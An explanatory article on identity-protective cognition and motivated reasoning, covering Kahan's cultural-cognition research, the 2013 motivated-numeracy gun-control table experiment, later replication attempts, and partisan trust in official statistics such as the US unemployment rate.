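# Identity-protective cognition and partisan trust in statistics

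## What identity-protective cognition is

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's own group. People who reason this way are quicker to trust a study, number or expert that supports what their group believes, and quicker to find fault with one that doesn't. American researchers in law and psychology named the tendency in the 2000s while trying to explain why people with different values also disagree about facts. It may play a part in partisan disputes over official statistics.

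One such dispute concerns the American unemployment rate, which the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every month. In February 2016, when Barack Obama was president and the rate was near 5 percent, the candidate Donald Trump told voters not to believe "those phony numbers" and put the true figure at 28, 29 or even 35 percent, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Jobs report no longer phony, Trump says, now that it's his*. In December, after winning the election, he still called the rate "totally fiction" (Fortune, 2017). In March 2017, after he took office, the Bureau announced 235,000 new jobs and a rate of 4.7 percent, down from 4.8. Trump's press secretary quoted him as saying, "They may have been phony in the past, but it's very real now." The Bureau had not changed its method in the meantime (CNN, 2017).

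A politician who talks like this may only be campaigning, but a supporter who heard both statements and agreed with each in turn has no election to win. The supporter may simply trust Trump on the economy, or may be showing support without believing either statement. Identity-protective cognition is a third explanation, in which the supporter sincerely weighs the figure but reaches a different conclusion depending on which side it helps.

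### A kind of motivated reasoning

Psychologists class identity-protective cognition as a form of motivated reasoning, in which people are guided by the wish to reach a particular conclusion as well as the wish to be right. Most later work builds on the account that the social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People with an accuracy goal want the correct answer, whatever it is, and take more trouble to find it. For example, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions. Someone with a directional goal instead searches memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want.

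Kunda argues that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they give up the conclusion if they cannot find enough evidence for it. They do not notice how selectively they search. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more easily than past failures, and feel that their record clearly supports that hope.

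Someone looking for a reason to reject the unemployment rate can easily find one, because the rate leaves out people who are not looking for work. Trump made use of this omission when he claimed far higher rates. Fortune traced one of his figures to a count that included retirees, students and others out of the workforce by choice. A voter who wants the official rate to be wrong will think of the people it omits, but may not think of them when the rate is good news, even though it still omits them.

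Any wish can serve as a directional goal. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan (2016) argues that in political cases the goal is to protect an identity, so people unconsciously form the beliefs that maintain their standing in a group united by shared values. Researchers have not settled how much identity differs from other motives. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy, and who may resist the news to protect a pleasure or because being a coffee drinker has become part of their identity. They find it plausible that the strength of motivated reasoning depends on relevance to identity, but they also cite evidence of motivated reasoning in abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on the self.

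Kunda recounts an objection from the 1970s that also applies here, that people reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions look more plausible given what they already believe. A prior belief is what a person thought, and how strongly, before seeing the new evidence, and it should affect what they conclude. In the arithmetic Kahan sets out, a person states the prior belief as odds and multiplies them by how much better the new evidence fits one hypothesis than its rival. If a jobs report fits a growing economy four times better than a stagnant one, a voter who began at odds of 2 to 1 in favor of growth ends at 8 to 1. A voter who began at 1 to 20 ends at 1 to 5 and still thinks the economy is stagnant, though both gave the report the same weight.

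Two people can therefore see the same figure and still disagree without either being biased. Identity-protective cognition changes the multiplier. When the report shows growth, the voter multiplies the odds by four if growth is the group's position, and by one, which leaves the odds unchanged, if it is not.

### The study behind the name

The term comes from research on fear. Surveys had repeatedly found that white men worry less than women and minorities about many dangers, including pollution, handguns, blood transfusions and red meat. Researchers called this the white-male effect. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) found the usual explanations inadequate. Poor access to scientific information could not be the reason, since the gaps persist among people of equal education, and the gap between the sexes appears even among scientists who specialize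 in risk. Women's role as caregivers could not be the reason either, since African-American men worry about as much as women do. Feeling politically powerless explained only some of the difference.

Their own proposal was that people dismiss claims that an activity is dangerous when their way of life honors that activity. To test this, they adapted a measure of cultural outlook from the work of Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky. One scale runs from hierarchy, the view that rank, sex or office should determine who gets what, to egalitarianism. The other runs from individualism, the view that people should fend for themselves, to solidarism, the view that they should look after one another. Respondents placed themselves on the scales by agreeing or disagreeing with 32 statements, such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country."

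In an April 2005 draft, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, reported on 1,844 American adults whom interviewers had reached by dialing telephone numbers at random. That procedure yields a probability sample, one in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection, so that researchers can estimate how far the results may stray from the truth about the whole country. Refusals weaken the guarantee, and by the researchers' conservative estimate only 42 percent responded. The draft gives these average scores for white respondents, where a higher number means that the group saw more danger:

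| Group | Environment | Guns | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist men | 2.61 | 2.05 | 2.55 |
| Hierarchical individualist women | 2.90 | 2.42 | 2.88 |
| Egalitarian solidarist men | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.32 |
| Egalitarian solidarist women | 3.35 | 3.06 | 2.23 |

Among hierarchical individualists, men rated every danger lower than women did, but among egalitarian solidarists the sexes did not differ significantly on any of them. When the researchers added a variable for hierarchical white men to their statistical model of environmental concern, neither sex nor race predicted the answers anymore. Kahan later wrote in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* that the white-male effect is really a "white male hierarch individualist effect."

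The abortion results give the theory its strongest support. Hierarchical people worried least about pollution and guns but most about the health risks of abortion, and white hierarchical women worried more about abortion than the men did. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that abortion rights seem to belittle motherhood, which gives such women their status. The explanation that men are less fearful would not have predicted it. The researchers were surprised, however, that black egalitarians saw more danger in abortion than white egalitarians did, a difference that cultural outlook could not explain.

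The survey is much weaker evidence for the mechanism than the name "identity-protective cognition" suggests. It recorded people's values and fears, but not their reasoning. The gun scale included two items on gun control itself, so part of the match between values and perceived risk is a match between values and policy opinions. In a 2005 paper, Kahan and colleagues acknowledged that several cognitive and social mechanisms might connect outlook to fear. They called the pattern "cultural status anxiety," after the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's work on groups that compete for esteem. They describe their 2007 article as a substantial revision of that paper. It used data from the same survey, but drew on the psychology of motivated cognition and introduced the new name.

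To test whether the conclusion of a piece of evidence changes how people treat it, researchers need to randomly assign which version each participant sees, so that the groups differ, on average, only in what they saw. Researchers can assign evidence this way, though they can't assign worldviews. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues later did this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, using a table of invented results about gun control. They also sorted people by party and ideology instead of cultural outlook, largely because other researchers use those measures. Most work on partisan trust in statistics uses the same design.

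### Why conforming can pay

Kahan's explanation for this kind of reasoning is closer to economics than to psychology, and it begins with how little a private citizen's opinion matters. If a man is wrong about climate change, his mistake may affect how he votes, what he buys and what he tells his neighbors. But none of this is large enough to change government policy or the risk that he or anyone else faces, so being wrong does him almost no harm.

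If the people someone depends on treat a position on climate change as a sign of loyalty, he can lose their trust, his reputation and perhaps his livelihood by taking the opposite one. He needs no scientific training to learn what they think, only ordinary social knowledge. As an individual, then, he does better by believing what his group believes, whichever way the evidence points. Kahan calls such reasoning "perfectly rational."

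But everyone else is in the same position. When they all conform, the public is slow to agree on facts that affect its safety, and everyone lives with the resulting policies. Nobody can fix this alone, because one person who breaks with their group doesn't change policy and still loses standing with the group. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons," by analogy with a shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze.

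The argument assumes that disagreeing with one's group does a person much more harm than being wrong about a fact, which is not always true. Someone deciding whether to quit a job, for example, has a private use for an accurate view of the labor market. The argument also needs more evidence for the social penalty. It is easier to imagine a person falling out with friends over climate change than over whether unemployment is 4.7 percent or 6 percent. Friends can also punish only what they see and hear, so a person could repeat the group's line in company and keep a private opinion. Kahan argues that the belief itself prompts the feelings and behavior that display allegiance, but insincere talk might serve nearly as well. The incentive alone is not enough to predict whether people will adopt the group's belief or only profess it.

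Kahan and colleagues limit the theory's scope, since very few factual questions become badges of group membership. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, whether cell phones give off dangerous radiation or whether a common currency works better than barter. Kahan and colleagues argue that on questions like these, people at every level of skill mostly reach the conclusion that the best evidence supports. Which questions become badges also varies by country. Hutmacher and colleagues note that gun regulation, which sharply divides Americans, is a far less prominent issue in many other places.

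Most official statistics, like antibiotics, are presumably not tied to partisan identity. The unemployment rate is unusual because neither party has a lasting position on it. A conservative and his friends can doubt climate change for decades, but a partisan view of unemployment has to reverse when the presidency changes parties. If identity protection is at work here, people show their group loyalty by approving of a president, and the unemployment rate matters only for what it implies about him.

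### The rival view: people do not understand the science

A more familiar explanation for disputes over facts is that the public understands science poorly. Kahan and colleagues call this the Science Comprehension Thesis. On this view, most people know little science, are easily deceived, and make quick, emotional judgments when they need to think slowly, such as giving more weight to a vivid accident than to a death rate. The remedy would be better education and clearer explanation.

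Both accounts allow for bias, so finding bias does not show which is right. They differ in what they predict about people who are good with numbers. If poor comprehension causes the conflict, these people should agree with one another more than other people do, whatever their politics. If identity causes it, skill should not bring more agreement and may deepen the division, since a skilled person is better at finding reasons for what the group already thinks. In their experiment with the gun-control table, Kahan and colleagues found the widest political division among the most numerate participants. However, *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a result from Britain that contradicts the prediction that more reflective people reason in a more motivated way.

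The comprehension thesis and identity protection are not the only possible explanations, as Kahan and colleagues say themselves. People with equal skill and no group to please could still disagree because they started with different beliefs or read different newspapers. If the comprehension thesis failed, identity protection would therefore not be the only explanation left.

### What it can mean to trust a statistic

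Much of the confusion in this field comes from the word "trust," which can mean three things. A person may read the 4.7 percent unemployment figure correctly, knowing that it is a share of the people working or looking for work and that a fall from 4.8 is small. They may believe that the figure is close to the truth. Or they may expect its publisher, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, to do honest and competent work next month too, whatever the result.

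People often understand a statistic without believing it, or believe it without trusting the agency that produced it. An economist can read a table correctly and think someone has falsified it. A voter who could not say what the unemployment rate measures may believe it because local shops are hiring, yet regard the Bureau as a tool of whichever party is in power. In March 2017, Trump accepted the new figure but, in his remark about the past, declined to vouch for the agency.

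Politics can enter at any of these points, but some take more effort than others. A person has to look at a table to misread it in a way that suits their politics, but can disbelieve a headline figure with little effort. Distrusting the publisher takes the least effort overall, because it lets the person dismiss every later figure from that source as well.

Identity-protective cognition usually works through a source cue, which is information about who published or endorsed a claim. Kahan imagines a man who is convinced that humans are not warming the climate and learns that the National Academy of Sciences disagrees. The man infers that its members have no expertise on the subject, so he gives their report no weight. Kahan offers this as a case of confirmation bias, in which a person weighs evidence by what he already believes. But a man who wanted to keep his place among fellow skeptics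 would say the same thing about the Academy, so an observer could not tell the two men apart by what they said.

Judging a figure by its source can also be reasonable, because few people can audit a labor survey and an agency's record is good evidence about its next release. A reader who dismisses a figure because of its source may be relying on that record, or may have formed a low opinion of the source in order to dismiss the figure. One way to tell is to see whether the reader's trust changes when the source and method stay the same but the figure favors a different party, as roughly happened with the unemployment rate in January 2017.

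## An experiment with a table about gun control

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues, including the psychologists Ellen Peters and Paul Slovic, showed 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers and asked what it meant. Some participants read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they came from a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Everyone saw the same numbers, but the researchers swapped the column labels for some participants, so that the correct answer favored the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

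They circulated the results as a working paper that September and published them in the journal *Behavioural Public Policy* in 2017. The experiment became the best-known evidence for motivated numeracy, the claim that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively and so disagree most along political lines about what data show. Attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) did not find the effect in a sample twice as large.

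The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants and ran the study online. About 36 percent were Democrats, 28 percent Republicans and 30 percent independents. Kahan and colleagues combined participants' answers about their party and how liberal or conservative they considered themselves into a single left-right scale. They classified participants by this scale rather than by their opinions on guns, assuming that liberal Democrats would rather learn that a ban cuts crime and conservative Republicans that it raises crime. A result is concordant if it is the one the reader's political side is assumed to prefer, and discordant if it is the opposite.

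Numeracy is the ability and disposition to reason with quantitative information. Participants took a test of nine word problems and got 3.7 right on average. Three of the problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an intuitive but wrong answer. To do well, people have to check their first impression, and they needed the same habit to read the table. Participants on the right scored about a third of a question higher than those on the left.

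### How the table misleads

Researchers call this kind of table, which counts cases by treatment and outcome, a contingency table. In the skin-cream story, medical researchers gave the cream to one group of patients and not to another, then counted how many rashes in each group had got better or worse after two weeks. In the gun story, a city government was deciding whether to ban private citizens from carrying concealed handguns. Researchers had compared cities that had recently enacted such a ban with cities that had none, and counted how many in each group had a rise or fall in crime over the next year.

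Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the numbers for the version in which the ban reduced crime. Participants did not see the last column, which works out the rates:

| | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share where crime went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

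Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban and in 107 of the 128 cities without one. Crime was therefore more likely to fall in cities with a ban (25.2 percent) than in cities without one (16.4 percent). A reader can see this without exact percentages, because increases outnumber decreases by about three to one in cities with a ban and by about five to one in the others.

Earlier research had shown that most people do not make this comparison. Many read along the top row, see that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in only 75, and conclude that the ban raises crime, without checking that crime rose in an even larger share of the cities without a ban. Others read down the first column and compare the 223 cities with a ban where crime rose to the 107 without one. They reach the same wrong conclusion because they overlook that the study included more than twice as many cities with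 a ban. The wording that Yu and Opfer adapted from the original even told participants that the groups differed in size.

Mother Jones' *Politics destroys math ability* (2013) gives a simpler example of the same trap. Suppose 200 of 300 people who take a pill get better, and 100 of 125 people who do nothing get better. Twice as many people recover with the pill, but the recovery rate is 67 percent with it and 80 percent without it.

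To make the version in which the ban increased crime, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings and kept the same numbers. Crime then fell in 223 of the cities with a ban and rose in 75. A reader who uses either shortcut concludes that the ban reduced crime, although crime rose in 25.2 percent of the cities with a ban and only 16.4 percent of those without. The researchers made the same swap for the skin cream, which gave four versions. Each participant saw one version and chose between two statements. In the gun-control versions, one statement was that cities with a ban were more likely to have a decrease in crime than cities without, and the other was that they were more likely to have an increase.

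### What the participants answered

Across the four versions, 59 percent of participants chose the wrong statement. Many of them were probably using a shortcut, since only about half would have been wrong if everyone had guessed.

More numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem, and the researchers detected no effect of politics. Even in the top half for numeracy, only 48 percent of people answered correctly. The figure was 75 percent for those at or above the 90th percentile, who had got at least seven of the nine test problems right.

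Equally numerate people who saw a gun version were right only 57 percent of the time. This figure combines people who would have welcomed the correct answer with people who would not. It also rests on few participants, since a tenth of the sample is about 110 people, split across four versions. To separate the effects of politics and skill, Kahan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,111 answers and used it to estimate how likely different kinds of people were to read each version correctly. In these estimates, a "low numeracy" person got three test problems right and a "high numeracy" person got seven. The sample averaged 3.7, so the low-numeracy person is fairly typical.

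The researchers then compared people on opposite political sides who had the same numeracy and saw the same gun version. At low numeracy, people on the side that the correct answer favored were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than people on the other side. At high numeracy, the gap was 45 points, which is 20 points wider, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 36 points for the increase. The researchers add that the result is similar but stronger when people are sorted by cultural outlook, as in their earlier survey of risk.

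Under the Science Comprehension Thesis, the gap should have shrunk instead. The model's estimates for each group show where the extra disagreement came from:

| Reader | Correct answer | Advantage of high over low numeracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | Ban lowers crime (concordant) | 32 (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | Ban raises crime (concordant) | 21 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat | Ban raises crime (discordant) | 11 (±20) |
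| Conservative Republican | Ban lowers crime (discordant) | 3 (±16) |

The headline "Politics destroys math ability" is too strong, because numerate people read results that fit their politics much better than less numerate people did. When the results conflicted with their politics, their advantage was too small to distinguish from zero, but the estimates do not show them doing worse.

Most of the widening came from one version of the table. When the correct answer was that the ban lowered crime, higher numeracy added 32 points for liberals and 3 for conservatives, widening the gap by 29 points. When the correct answer was that the ban raised crime, the gap widened by only 10. The margins of error are large enough that the difference between 29 and 10 could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the 20-point average as fixed.

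The researchers had not predicted that a person of average politics and numeracy would be 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban raised crime than when it showed that the ban lowered crime. They suggest that many people across the political spectrum already expected the ban to fail. When the table showed that the ban raised crime, readers who took a shortcut would wrongly conclude that it worked, and those who doubted this would have reason to look again. If the researchers are right, beliefs about gun bans influenced how people read the table, whether or not those beliefs came from party loyalty. Critics have since objected that such beliefs, rather than party loyalty, could also explain the main result.

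### Why skill might widen the gap

Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in effort. Comparing the two rates takes work, and they argue that people do it only when they sense, consciously or not, that they have something to gain.

If a liberal Democrat who is good with numbers sees the version in which the ban raised crime, she may glance at the top row, where crime fell in 223 cities and rose in 75, and conclude that the ban works. Because she likes this answer, she stops there and gets the question wrong, just as a less numerate liberal would. In the version in which the ban lowered crime, the same glance suggests that the ban made things worse. She dislikes that answer, so she checks it by comparing the rates and finds the right one. A less numerate liberal may dislike the first impression just as much but is less likely to find what is wrong with it. For conservatives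 the pattern is reversed, because they welcome the impression that the ban failed and doubt the impression that it worked.

On this account, numerate people are selective without noticing it, and they do not get the sums wrong on purpose. In each case the woman's reason for her answer seems good to her. When the raw counts are unwelcome, a numerate person can use the rates to build the kind of persuasive case that Kunda described.

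A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the numbers and chose the answer that suited their party. Kahan and colleagues reply that if everyone had done this, less numerate people would have found the concordant answer as often as the more numerate, since knowing which answer their party prefers takes no arithmetic. In fact, they found it less often. But this reply does not account for the 25-point gap among the less numerate. People who cannot make the comparison should mostly fall for a shortcut in both versions and so differ little by party. Some of them may well have guessed in their party's favor. Selective effort explains why the gap grew with numeracy better than it explains why the gap existed at all.

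The researchers inferred participants' effort from the pattern of answers and did not observe it directly. A numerate liberal who wrongly answered that the ban lowered crime may have stopped at her first impression, as they suppose, but she would have made the same error if she had compared the rates, disliked the result and given the other answer anyway.

The gun story also differs from the skin-cream story in how the groups were formed. The medical researchers decided who got the cream, but the cities passed their own bans, perhaps because crime was already a problem there. A careful reader could doubt that the bans caused any change in crime, even though the statements only compared how often crime rose or fell. This doubt might help explain why the most numerate people did worse on guns than on skin cream. It would produce a party gap only if people raised it mainly when they disliked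 the result, which would also be motivated reasoning.

*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) points out that both shortcuts always led to the wrong answer in the original experiment. Its results therefore apply most directly to tables that are hard to read and misleading at first sight. People usually see official statistics in a much simpler form. Someone who hears that unemployment fell from 4.8 to 4.7 percent has no second calculation to make, and so little opportunity to use numerical skill selectively in reading the figure. They could still use that skill to dispute the figure, for instance by working out how many people the rate leaves out, but the experiment did not test this.

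Kahan and colleagues argue that teaching people science and critical reasoning is valuable but will not end disputes like the one over guns, because skilled people will use what they learn to defend their side. They would rather keep factual questions from becoming signs of group membership. Yet by their estimates, higher numeracy improved accuracy on the gun table by about 17 points, averaged over the four groups in the table above. A more numerate public might therefore be more divided over such data but still read it correctly more often.

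### Reading a result without believing it

The experiment tested whether participants could tell what a study had found, not whether they believed it, so their answers do not show whether anyone's opinion of gun control changed. Some participants may have confused the two questions. Baker and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to separate what evidence implies from what they think is true overall. If a participant thought the question was about gun bans in general and answered with an opinion, the researchers could have recorded that answer as a mistake in reading the data.

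The experiment has even less to do with trust in whoever publishes a statistic. The gun story didn't give the researchers' names, employers or political views, so participants had no such cues to react to. Washburn and Skitka measured trust separately in a similar experiment, reported in *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*. They first asked participants to interpret numerical results, then told them the correct interpretation and asked how much they agreed with the researchers and trusted them. Liberals and conservatives were similarly motivated to deny findings that conflicted with their attitudes.

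Correcting how someone reads a figure may not make them trust it more. Khanna and Sood also gave people data from a study and offered some of them a small payment to report accurately what they had learned. When the facts were unwelcome, the people offered payment became more biased in judging how credible those facts were. A voter who reads an unwelcome unemployment figure correctly may likewise decide that it is false.

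## Whether numerate people are more biased

Kahan and colleagues drew two conclusions from the gun-control table, and these have fared very differently since. They concluded that people read the table more accurately when the result matched their politics, and that this advantage was larger among people who were good with numbers. Either could be true without the other. If a matching result made everyone ten percentage points more accurate, people would be biased, but numerate people would be no more biased than anyone else.

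Motivated numeracy refers only to the conclusion about numerate people, though researchers sometimes also use the name for the advantage of concordant results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, wrote that they "reproduce the motivated numeracy effect", but added in the same sentence that they found no extra polarization among numerate participants. They had reproduced the advantage of concordant results. Counting successful replications from abstracts can therefore easily give the wrong total.

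### A test on a national sample

When other researchers failed to find the numeracy effect, the original team replied that a fair test needs a large, representative sample of Americans, and that the failures might come from using small samples of people who were easy to recruit. To address this, Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 adults from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organization NORC recruits by probability sampling. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Stagnaro and colleagues also registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose their analysis after seeing the results.

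Each participant got one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants stated their own position on the topic and took a nine-question numeracy test. They then read about a study that compared cities with and without a policy, and said whether the policy had increased or decreased the problem it was meant to address. The study's results appeared in a table with the same four numbers as the original, and which conclusion was correct varied at random.

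Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result was concordant with their politics. More numerate participants also did better, and numeracy helped about equally on both kinds of table. The same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points on concordant tables and 11.0 points on discordant ones.

The interaction, which measures how much the concordant advantage changes as numeracy rises, is the direct test of motivated numeracy. It was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point. If numeracy made no difference to that advantage, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero 94 percent of the time (P = 0.94). A high P-value can mean that a study was too small to detect a real effect, but this sample was large and the estimate was almost zero.

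The 9.3-point gap is also much smaller than the 25- and 45-point gaps in the original experiment. The original gaps came from a model that compared liberal Democrats with conservative Republicans, so they are not quite comparable with the 9.3-point gap. Even so, someone who knew only the original experiment would probably have expected a gap of more than 9 points.

The original experiment was about guns, but the results from participants who saw the gun table show no sign of an effect specific to that topic. A concordant result raised accuracy by 19 points among those below the median in numeracy and by only 2 points among those above it. If anything, the more numerate people were less biased about guns, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). Taxes were the only topic on which the pattern resembled the original, and that result was not significant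 either (P = 0.069). Only about 470 people saw each topic, and with five topics, one or two such patterns could easily be chance. The gun result alone is therefore no more precise than the original, and the evidence against motivated numeracy comes mainly from the five topics together.

Stagnaro and colleagues found that numerate people of both parties read more tables correctly, but that a politically welcome answer improved their accuracy as much as everyone else's. These results do not support the Science Comprehension Thesis, which predicts that the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers shrinks as skill rises.

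### What other researchers found

The argument over replication had begun with a much smaller study, Ballarini and Sloman's (2017) *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, in which 76 Brown University undergraduates each interpreted nine sets of data, some in tables and some in charts. Students did better on results that fit their views, by about 25 points among both the more and the less numerate. The researchers wrote in their abstract that they had "failed to replicate" the numeracy effect. But their main analysis covered only 55 students. They could also test the theory only on liberals, because 1 percent of the group called themselves conservative.

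Kahan objected by email that readers would take this as a failed replication when the study was too small to be one. The statistician Andrew Gelman published the exchange in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Sloman at first conceded that they had not failed to replicate any specific study, but later stood by the report, arguing that they had more data because each student had answered several problems. Gelman sided with Kahan.

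Mark Brandt, in a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, explained why the extra problems did not help much. They give a better measure of how the same few students handle welcome and unwelcome data, but a comparison of numerate with less numerate people depends on how many of each take part. A reader of Gelman's post gave an example of how a small sample can mislead. One researcher finds an effect with P = 0.03. Another repeats the study with a third as many people, gets P = 0.25 and announces a failure to replicate, although the two measured effects are almost identical.

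Kahan and Peters also replied formally in a 2017 paper, *Rumors of the "Non-Replication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated*, which reported a successful replication of their own. Connor and colleagues say it had 1,596 participants, but add that replications by other laboratories are more persuasive. Nurse and Grant replicated the effect in Australia, testing 504 people with data on climate change. Stagnaro and colleagues list this as the only successful independent replication, compared with six failures and three mixed results.

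The largest attempt, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), is among the mixed results. It repeated the original experiment with 3,000 people and, according to Yu and Opfer, found no general tendency for political differences to grow with numeracy. Baker and colleagues gave 1,202 Americans six problems each, on guns, health insurance, welfare, climate change and two neutral medical topics. Participants at every skill level did better when the answer suited their politics, and the gap was no wider among the numerate.

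European researchers had to change the topic because gun control divides few Europeans. Lind and colleagues asked 1,015 people in Sweden to read data on refugees and crime. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69.3 percent of Lind's participants answered correctly when the result fitted their outlook and 50.5 percent when it did not. This 19-point gap is about twice the one in Stagnaro's American experiment, but again it was not wider among numerate people.

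Connor and colleagues showed participants a table in which a strict entry policy for immigrants either reduced or increased radicalization. They recruited 746 people, mostly British, and measured their worldviews on the scales of hierarchy and individualism that Kahan had used to study risk. They found the concordant advantage but no effect of numeracy on it. This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ran out of money before reaching the 1,600 participants they had planned for. By their own calculation, a sample of 746 could reliably detect a numeracy effect only if it was well above the size of the concordant advantage they found. Participants had also spent ten minutes researching the topic online before they saw the table, and there was no comparison group that hadn't done this research.

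Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found that Democrats and Republicans were equally accurate in interpreting data, whichever conclusion the data supported. In late October 2020, days before the presidential election, they showed 1,500 Americans invented data about the pandemic. The political topics were lockdowns, masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted as a treatment.

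Beliefs that had nothing to do with party still had a large effect in that experiment. One table compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. When it showed that the cough was more common with COVID-19, 84 percent answered correctly, but 91 percent answered incorrectly when it showed the opposite, apparently because they already associated the cough with COVID-19. On the political tables, numeracy did not predict accuracy, which suggests that few people worked out the rates. If so, numerate people had little chance in this experiment to use their skill, whether selectively or not.

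Yu and Opfer's experiment is the hardest to interpret. They recruited 1,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and used the original stories about guns and skin cream. Numeracy did not widen the political gap, and when the correct answer was that the ban raised crime, the gap was narrower among the numerate. But when they grouped participants by their prior beliefs about gun control or the cream, numeracy was associated with a larger advantage for results that matched those beliefs. This was true even for the skin cream, on which no party has a position, so it is hard to see what identity the participants could have been protecting.

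In the same data, more numerate people were less likely to answer correctly when the ban or the cream reduced the problem. Neither theory predicts this, so it should lower confidence in both results. Perhaps some careless participants chose the first option listed, which was that the problem had decreased. They would have been right in those versions without reading the table, and if they also scored poorly on the numeracy test, higher numeracy would have appeared to reduce accuracy.

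The table below summarizes these experiments:

| Study | Participants | Political topics | More accurate when concordant? | Wider gap among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Guns | Yes | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 people | Guns | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 American students | Guns, police training, affirmative action | Yes | No |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
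| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 Americans | Guns, health insurance, welfare, climate change | Yes | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 people | Guns | Yes | Not consistently |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 people in Sweden | Refugees and crime | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans | COVID-19 | No | No |
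| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Guns and four others | Yes | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 Americans | Guns | Yes | Not by party |

The larger independent experiments agree with a simple count of studies, which gives a sample of 55 students the same weight as a national sample. People in several countries read data more accurately when it fits their views, with COVID-19 as the clear exception. The claim that more numerate people are more biased rests mainly on two experiments by the team that proposed it and one by an independent group in Australia. The original estimate was also so imprecise that the true effect could have been small.

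Yu and Opfer suggest another explanation, that the effect appears only where people's politics closely match their beliefs about the topic. In their own sample, politics only weakly predicted beliefs about gun control. This might explain some of the failures to find the effect, but it does not fit the largest American one, because Stagnaro and colleagues had pretested their topics to make sure they strongly divided Democrats and Republicans.

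Even a solid numeracy effect might not be evidence for identity protection. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a paper in the philosophy of psychology, argues that the process Kahan describes involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning." On Kahan's account, a numerate person's politics affects when she compares the rates, but she never distorts a calculation to get the result she wants. One could reply that checking only unwelcome answers is itself a bias, and Kunda's account of motivated reasoning includes this kind of selective search. Whether the effect counts as motivated reasoning therefore depends largely on how the term is defined.

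### Science literacy and climate change

Kahan and colleagues had reason to expect the numeracy effect before they ran the gun experiment. In 2012 they published a survey of how Americans perceive the risks of climate change. The Cultural Cognition Project cites that survey, along with surveys by the researcher Hamilton, as evidence that people with more science literacy, numeracy or education are more politically divided.

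A survey can show that skilled people are further apart in their views, but not why. They may have used their skill to defend their group's position. They may also follow the news more closely, and so know better what their own side thinks and hear more of its arguments. The table experiments address this problem by giving everyone the same data.

Later work cast doubt on how general the pattern was. In *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication* (2023), Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked Americans about a wide range of contested scientific questions. They found little partisan disagreement on most of them, and only weak evidence that better reasoners were more divided. Better reasoners generally held beliefs closer to those of scientists, and basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs.

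The two findings can both be true, because polarization and accuracy are different measures. Suppose that among people with little scientific knowledge, 60 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives accept that humans are warming the climate, and that among people with more knowledge, 90 percent of liberals and 50 percent of conservatives do. The gap doubles from 20 points to 40, yet the more knowledgeable people on both sides are closer to the scientific view. If the conservative figure instead fell from 40 percent to 30, the more knowledgeable conservatives would be further from it. Polarization rises with scientific literacy in both cases, but only the second would suggest that skill leads people away from the evidence.

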